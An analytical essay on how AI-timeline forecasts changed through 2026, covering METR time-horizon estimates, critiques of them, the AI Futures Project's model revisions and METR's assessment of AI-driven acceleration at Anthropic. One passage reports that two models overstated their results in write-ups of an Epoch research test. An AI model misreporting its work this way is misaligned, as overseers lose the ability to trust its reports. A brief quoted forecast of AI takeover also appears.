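The top-right figure reuses the old estimates for the oldest models. Much of the change came from measuring the same models again. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. The new figure for models since 2023 is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. A forecaster who shortened a timeline because of version 1.1 was reacting to a better, or at least different, way of measuring. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties.

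### What 5 to 66 hours means

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 because the model failed so few of the long tasks. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

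In March, METR (2026) published a test of how far its own analytical choices mattered. It had just fixed the error that inflated the figure to 14.5 hours, a penalty term that made every fitted curve too shallow. Other reasonable choices would have lowered the result further:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As published after the correction | 12 hours |
| Treating every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10 to 11 hours |
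| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | About 8 hours (roughly 5 to 12) |
| Leaving out the tasks METR has made public | 7.2 hours |

In the third row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly lowers its score. When a strong model fails an easy task, the fitted curve becomes shallower and takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

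The error bars matter less for forecasting than their width suggests, because the whole interval implies a doubling time shorter than seven months. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour is taken as exact, a rise to 12 hours within about a year means a doubling every 3.3 months. A rise to 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, means a doubling every 5 months, and a rise to 66 hours, the top, means one every 2 months. The interval doesn't settle whether doublings are themselves speeding up, which Lifland and Kokotajlo's dates depend on most.

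In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart, the most-watched measure of AI progress, had nearly reached the limit of its reliable range.

### Greenblatt, later and then earlier

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, revised his forecast twice in under a year, in opposite directions. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research and development by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, he lowered that chance to 15%, and the chance by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

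By his calculation, AI progress sped up in 2025, with the time horizon doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. But he had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by that summer, and GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. He lowered his forecast because the possibility of that larger jump had been raising it. He acknowledged that the year's progress also made an early plateau less likely, which on its own would have raised his figure for 2033.

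Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as he expected before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% success, while Kokotajlo gave about 35%. Greenblatt also expected automating research engineering to take roughly two more years after that point, because benchmark tasks are easier than the job. Given those beliefs, steady fast progress isn't enough to bring full automation by 2029.

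By spring he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to a bit below 30%, perhaps 26%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He gave 30% for a slightly weaker milestone. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, and Claude Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. He had also been testing AI on huge software projects whose results are easy to check. An AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes, so individual mistakes don't make the project fail. In two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

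He had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly over 100. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he estimated the horizon at a half or a third of METR's figure. The same model might therefore have a horizon of hours on some tasks and months on others, depending on how easily it can check its own work.

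Greenblatt also reported evidence on the other side. On a hard AI research problem, his system made only between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding ideas and choosing among them. He thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its general ability to act on its own. His reading would look too cautious if that judgment caught up quickly, and too bold if AI became excellent at checkable software but research did not speed up. He also made a testable prediction that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of the checkable projects that take people years or decades and need few new ideas.

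### Objections to the tasks and the people

Nathan Witkin thinks forecasters can learn almost nothing from METR's chart. His first objection, in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are artificial, because they are scored automatically, a single mistake is rarely penalized, and no other people are involved. In METR's 2025 results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

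He is right that models perform worse on messier tasks, but forecasts depend mainly on the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Even those messier tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs, however, so one can still doubt that test results carry over to real work.

Witkin's second objection is that models may have seen the answers. He counts public solutions for about 34% of all HCAST tasks. METR says that about 15% of the version 1.1 suite is public, and that most models do about as well without those tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception, since its horizon is 40% shorter without them. Nearly all of its extra success on the public tasks came from a few machine-learning research tasks, a type it is unusually good at, and Anthropic told METR that it had not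 trained on any of the public ones. Its skill at such tasks is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but the public tasks still mattered most for the model that moved the most forecasts in early 2026.

Witkin objects most strongly to the human completion times. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If METR's testers took three times as long as they should have on every task, correcting this would cut every horizon to a third without changing the slope of the trend. Any date taken from the trend would move about six months later if horizons double every four months.

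An error confined to the longest tasks would weaken the evidence for acceleration more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 4 hours instead of 12, the horizon grew from its predecessor's one hour by two doublings in a year instead of 3.6. That is one doubling every six months, which removes most of the acceleration. Kwa, who describes the method's limits for METR (2026), credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with noticing this weakness. Kwa still trusts the long-run slope because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so no plausible timing error would change it much.

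Witkin's conclusion suits someone who already thinks that success on artificial tests is weak evidence of how well AI can do real jobs. A similar doubling time on unpublished, everyday work, timed with a broad sample of engineers, would be evidence against it, but nobody has collected that data.

### Half the time

Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May, after the result for Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed many people online. He largely accepted the numbers but questioned their significance. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that things that double early on usually stop doubling, as a baby's weight does. Marcus has long held that unreliability is the main fault of language models. He attributes many recent gains to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, which help most where a program can verify the answer.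 If he is right, rapid progress in coding is to be expected and is only weak evidence of progress in other areas.

Near a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again helps only with the mixed group. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, concludes that a company can't let all its staff go while AI always fails at a third of the work.

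Forecasts that require more reliability give later dates. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. That is 2.3 doublings behind, or nine months if horizons double every four months. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was roughly one hour and the 50% horizon 12 hours, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months at the same pace. Either reliability is falling further behind or the 12-hour estimate is too high. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about version 1.1, thought the 80% trend had already returned to its earlier slope. But METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

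Marcus would prefer results at 95% or 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. The whole suite has 228 tasks, so Marcus and the people he criticizes are arguing about a quantity that nobody can yet measure.

He predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many online jobs AI can do. A much higher score would be evidence against his view that the gains are confined to work that software can check.

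### The April 2026 revision

Kokotajlo and Lifland read the same few months as a reason to expect AI sooner. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for TED-AI came about a year and a half earlier as well. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives several reasons, and they are of different kinds:

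| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which kept to the fast trend | New data |
| METR's version 1.1 | Old models measured again |
| Further analysis of the doubling time in existing results | Judgment |
| Kokotajlo's required horizon for an AC cut from 3 years to 1 | Judgment, prompted by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after release | New data from outside the model |
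| Researchers at AI companies repeating that automated research is close | Testimony, with little weight |

The first three led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. The fourth is the easiest to criticize, because the required horizon is a guess about what the job demands, while an impressive new model is evidence about what AI can do. Kokotajlo could reasonably answer that the only way to learn what a given horizon means in practice is to see how much a model with a 12-hour horizon gets done. But a forecaster who lowers the required horizon whenever AI impresses him counts the same success in both the trend and the target.

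In this case the effect was small. When Lifland changed Kokotajlo's settings one at a time, a half-month change in the doubling time moved the AC date by four months, and each doubling of the required horizon moved it by about two. At those rates, the faster doubling time brought Kokotajlo's date forward by about a year, and the lower requirement brought it forward by about three months. Lifland's own forecast supports this, because he left his requirement at 125 years and his median still moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's.

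The April revision rests mainly on a belief that doublings will stay this fast. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the same trend would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly, which Kokotajlo had also argued in December. He moved away from that view after three more models fit the fast trend, but that was only a few months of evidence, and a slowdown might take two years to show. A return to seven-month doublings would be the clearest evidence against him and Lifland.

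### Grading the scenario

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* also drew on a comparison of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. In February they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

Results varied widely across the individual predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about \$20 billion, above the predicted \$18 billion, but its valuation reached \$500 billion four months late. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. The 80% time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, or 0.66 times the pace of the project's faulty published curve.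 The overall average also depended on the method, since counting every prediction equally instead of grouping them by category gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

One objection was that this average mixes what AI can do with what companies spend. Spending is an input to AI progress, while the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up research, known as uplift. On uplift, the pace was only 17%. If spending is on schedule but its results lag, each dollar is buying less progress than the scenario assumed, which a single average doesn't show.

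The 17% exaggerates the shortfall because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. In an invented example, a scenario has uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.50, but its authors later decide that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, uplift has risen by 0.05 of a predicted 0.30, or 17%. The actual rise of 0.20 is two-thirds of the predicted one. Kokotajlo also replied that revenue is fairly direct evidence of what AI can do, and by spring revenue was ahead of the scenario.

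If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. These projections assume that the 65% ratio holds throughout. Many skeptics also expected the events graded so far, and the disputed part of the scenario, in which AI takes over research within months, does not begin until 2027.

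By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August they raised it to 70–90%. New data accounted for some of the rise, but they had also dropped older predictions from the comparison. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so dropping them would have removed the SWE-bench miss.

### Uplift and revenue in August 2026

In its next forecast, on 16 August, the AI Futures Project supplemented time horizons with two other ways of estimating when AI becomes good enough, because the required horizon and the shape of the trend were still so uncertain.

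The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. With no help from AI the factor is 1, so the benefit is uplift minus 1, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this benefit grows exponentially. If uplift is $u_0$ now and $u_{AC}$ when an AC arrives, and the benefit doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

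Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. That gives $5\log_2 19$, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time shows what the date depends on:

| Setting | Wait in months | AC date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.6 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
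| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Benefit doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Benefit doubles every 12 months | 51 | November 2030 |

The choice of target matters much less than it did in forecasts based on time horizons. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling, while the time horizons Kokotajlo and Lifland required were seven doublings apart. Most of the uncertainty now comes from disagreement about how much AI already helps. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave a factor of 4. Greenblatt estimated 1.6 in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

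The doubling time is even less certain. It comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys, which put uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. Taken literally, the gain above 1 had doubled every two months. The project lengthened that to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He argued that staff may exaggerate, but that this distorts the trend only if they exaggerate more than before. However, the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean, so the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing.

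Faster coding also speeds up research by less than the uplift figure suggests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power.

The other new method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, roughly a year's progress. The project extended that relationship to the revenue it guessed a company would have on reaching an AC. It assumed that revenue growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

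Each author then weighted the three methods, and the model combined the results. The group gave uplift the most weight because its target is clearer and its trend looks closer to a plain exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure, and they track coding ability more directly than revenue, which also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since he hadn't calculated the results before choosing his inputs. But he chose all the inputs himself, and all three methods use the same model and the same projections of computing power. The authors conceded that they might have unconsciously steered toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting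 his uplift parameters.

They also adjusted the combined result differently. Kokotajlo moved it one month earlier, because AI 2027 seemed to be running at about 75% speed. Lifland moved his later, again for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model too confident and cut its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland and colleagues give the dates by which each considered an AC 10%, 50% and 90% likely:

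| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three largely agree about the earliest plausible date, but they are 40 years apart at the 90% mark. Most of their disagreement is therefore about what happens if AI doesn't arrive soon.

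The August dates aren't strictly comparable with April's. The authors had never agreed whether to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down, so some forecasts did and others didn't. From August, all the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology permits, which would make the date earlier for any author who had allowed for a slowdown.

With that caveat, Kokotajlo and Lifland had since December each moved their AC medians about two years earlier, but the medians were still a little over two years apart. When a reader asked which milestones might resolve the difference, Lifland admitted it was somewhat concerning that the difference had persisted.

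## METR's November 2026 report and the return to a 2027 forecast

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. On 10 November both men said that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues said the biggest of their several reasons for the change was a report METR had published five days earlier on the pace of work inside Anthropic.

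### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz quotes their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, at length on his blog, thezvi. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in algorithms and training, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code, and figures for spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

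The main public evidence is a benchmark trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which includes some private benchmarks. Since October 2025, its models' AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Outsiders could not have worked this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October and had not released them. Anthropic's own document on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR got a higher figure because it included the newest models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the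 pace had otherwise stayed the same.

METR's overall estimate is less precise than the benchmark figure. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because the trend steepened around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

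Staff reports support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. Staff also said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working alone.

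METR says its estimate may be too high because the index favors tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It says the estimate may also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because benchmark scores have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects. METR finds no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it has changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident.

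### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Model predicts how much AI itself speeds up progress, so Lifland and colleagues needed only that part of METR's figure. They put it at 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72. For METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

Accelerating all progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated, much as Todd did, that engineers working 1.6 times as fast raised the overall pace only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. If the same relationship holds at higher speeds, raising the overall pace 1.7-fold would require engineers to work four to six times as fast.

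The AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach that level of acceleration until about five months later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that reality lagged the scenario most in AI's effect on research speed. If METR is right, reality was ahead of the scenario on that measure by November. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo's own model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's.

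### Keeping only the futures that match

The group then asked what their model would predict if METR's surprising estimate were right. They left the equations and the range of values for each parameter unchanged. The model simulates many futures, each with randomly drawn parameters. They kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR had estimated, and looked at when an SAR arrived in them. The median was February 2027, three months away.

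This is a crude form of Bayes' rule. A set of parameters gets a likelihood of one if it produces a match and zero if it doesn't, and the remaining sets keep their relative weights. A strict filter treats 1.7 as certain, though METR's range is wide.

The date is so early because in most of the surviving futures, AI already had unusually good research taste in September 2026. In the median case, it matched a median researcher. AI then takes over more of the work, which speeds up research further. But the evidence for such good taste is thin. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In that account, AI makes it easy to try many ideas, but people and experiments still sort the good ones from the bad.

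Lifland and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which required an acceleration of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. Under this filter, an SAR arrived later. An increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but slower than the typical rise in futures that pass only the November test. Most futures had too little acceleration in the spring to reach 1.7 by November at an ordinary pace, so those that reached it tended to be ones where AI was already improving explosively, which soon produces an SAR.

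### Why a surprise makes the tail matter

When a forecaster conditions on an event that was unlikely under the model, the answer comes entirely from the small group of simulations in which it happened. Those simulations hardly affected the original forecast, so nobody had much reason to check them.

In an invented model, 36 of 1,000 simulated futures show an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November 2026. In 26 of these, AI has very good research taste and an SAR arrives in early 2027. In the other ten, coding tools help more than usual but AI has poor research taste, and an SAR arrives in 2030. The median arrival date across the 36 is early 2027. If the modelers had found strong coding tools slightly more plausible, so that another 30 of the 1,000 futures resembled those ten, the original forecast would hardly have changed. But 40 of the 66 futures with the acceleration would then have an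 SAR in 2030, so the median forecast after observing that acceleration would be 2030.

A surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a model is sound, and something happens that had a 4% chance under the model but a 30% chance under a vague alternative ("something else is going on"). By Bayes' rule, their confidence in the model should fall from 90% to about 55%. A forecaster who only filters assumes that the model is still right and that one of its unlikely outcomes has occurred.

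For this reason the authors also looked for faults in the model, considering different parameter values and changes to its structure. They called this work highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusions. The first possible fault they list is that coding AI just short of an Automated Coder may speed up research more than the model assumes. That could explain the 1.7 without unusually good taste, and an SAR could then arrive later than February.

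### The simpler extrapolations

The group's final forecast, that an SAR will probably arrive at some point in 2027, doesn't depend on the filtered model alone. They set several simpler methods beside it:

| Method | Date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
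| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's records of how many research tasks AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method is the easiest to defend because it doesn't assume any further acceleration. It extrapolates the past year's pace, which was above the historical rate, to estimate when AI's taste will reach the required level. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

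The next row has two dates because it is unclear when the acceleration began. Each point on the index seems to add more uplift than the last, and both dates assume this pattern continues. If AI was already helping a year ago, as staff said, the increase since then has been slower and an SAR arrives in December. If AI made no meaningful difference a year ago, the whole increase happened in 12 months and the same method gives July. A skeptic who dismisses last year's staff reports but accepts METR's estimate therefore gets the earlier date.

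Davidson's model gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if AI can rapidly improve itself without more chips. Erdil doubts that it can, so he could accept the model's calculation without accepting its date.

The forecast from Anthropic's task records depends on how hard the last tasks are to automate. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research work end to end early in the year and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extended the same data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight extension assumes that the last quarter of the work will be automated as quickly as the first, which Kwa also had to assume in his eight-parameter model. Todd's result isn't independent support for the AI Futures Project's,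 because both come from the same records.

These methods rely on about a year of one company's experience. They agree partly because they share that data, and if that year was atypical, they will all be wrong.

All the dates also assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. That was a bigger assumption in November than in the summer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The forecasters were also asking for a pause. If companies or governments agree to one, 2027 could pass without an SAR, which would neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

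### Who moved and who didn't

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to Rodriguez, he said after the report that he had been seriously wrong and called it a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years.

Greenblatt had said in advance what evidence would shorten his timelines. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he considered the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's April staff survey. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if every technical employee could instead work four hours in each hour. He thought this very unlikely, but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. By the rough conversion above, METR's estimate implies an uplift of about that size. His revision was therefore consistent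 with what he had written, though the evidence was METR's judgment and not the better survey he might have wanted.

Zvi Mowshowitz made only what he called minor updates toward faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, having already made the major ones. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5. Anyone who believed that figure only had to raise their estimate from 1.5 to 1.9, while Greenblatt had to raise his from 1.3 at most. Even after the report, Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project thought it likely.

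METR's staff were divided beforehand. Mowshowitz says that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and METR writes that marked acceleration would have been surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power. But in July Kwa (2026) had argued that AI was more than doubling the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift above two. He noted that others at METR disagreed. Even if AI did double researchers' output, the overall pace of progress could have increased by much less.

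Other forecasts became even more drastic. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave AI companies about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within a year, according to Rodriguez. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Neither forecast is for an SAR, and Christiano's depends on how AI would behave as well as on how capable it becomes.

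### What the benchmark trend can bear

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but thinks they partly reflect a one-off jump. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a jump of this kind. Allowing for it, Ord thinks the trend shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast, according to Rodriguez.

There is good evidence that the jump was unusual. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that Mythos Preview was an improvement of about 2.9 time-horizon doublings over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. By Anthropic's own figures, its models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on AECI, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it.

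As a rough check, an acceleration of 1.9 on a trend of 13.6 points a year means a gain of about 26 points. Subtracting the one-off jump of 5.8 points leaves about 20, which is about 1.5 times the old rate and close to Ord's result. Even if AI caused all of the remaining acceleration, Greenblatt's old range of up to 1.3 would not have been far off. This calculation assumes that AI did not contribute to the jump and that the jump won't happen again. If companies can now keep training larger models, the extra speed is real, whether or not AI caused it.

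METR's result is fairly robust to other changes. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave about a doubling. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after checking what he could with public data.

The acceleration is smaller when Anthropic is compared with its competitors than when it is compared with its own past. When Mythos Preview appeared, Naam argued that it broke Claude's trend but not the industry's, because Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models and was now narrowly ahead. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz replied that Claude should be compared with Claude, because whatever had made earlier versions score badly on these benchmarks would affect the new one too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have been catching up, which is easier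 than leading because a company can copy what has worked for others. If that explains the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should slow now that it is in front.

Benchmark progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models first appeared in 2024, so they can't by themselves explain a trend that steepened in October 2025, but they do show that one new technique can accelerate benchmark progress.

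AI models were much less impressive in a direct test of research ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) described asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In their write-ups, both models overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

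This is compatible with METR's finding, because people who pick the ideas and hand the rest to AI could still work much faster. It fits badly with the filtered model, in which AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. Epoch could not test Anthropic's unreleased models, which might have done much better.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan generalize the point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. AECI mostly measures performance on checkable tasks, so they could accept METR's entire benchmark result without expecting an SAR in 2027.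 A sharp rise in AI's ability to choose research directions would be evidence against their view, but the public part of METR's report contains little about that ability.

Benchmarks can also understate real progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been improving much faster, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Naam collected the best evidence of slow progress on real work, and it comes from OpenAI and Google. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released any as detailed. The two sides are therefore arguing largely from different companies' data, and Anthropic may have sped up while the others did not.

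### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark trend is only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed the public to see, and isn't METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

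Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers can't rule out that the company is hiding weak evidence.

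What an outsider learns, then, isn't the data but the fact that METR, having seen the data, reached this conclusion. How much that should move someone depends on how likely METR would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose two readers both start with a 20% belief that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, and both think METR would report this 80% of the time if it were true. They differ only about the chance of the same report if it were false:

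| | Trusts METR | Doubts METR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this report if the claim is false | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 2 |
| Belief afterwards | 67% | 33% |

The two readers agreed completely about AI beforehand. If they could see the data, they could argue about what it shows, and their opinions of METR would matter less. Because of the redactions, their conclusions depend mostly on those opinions. For Aumann's theorem to apply here, their common prior would have to include a shared view of how METR and Anthropic behave.

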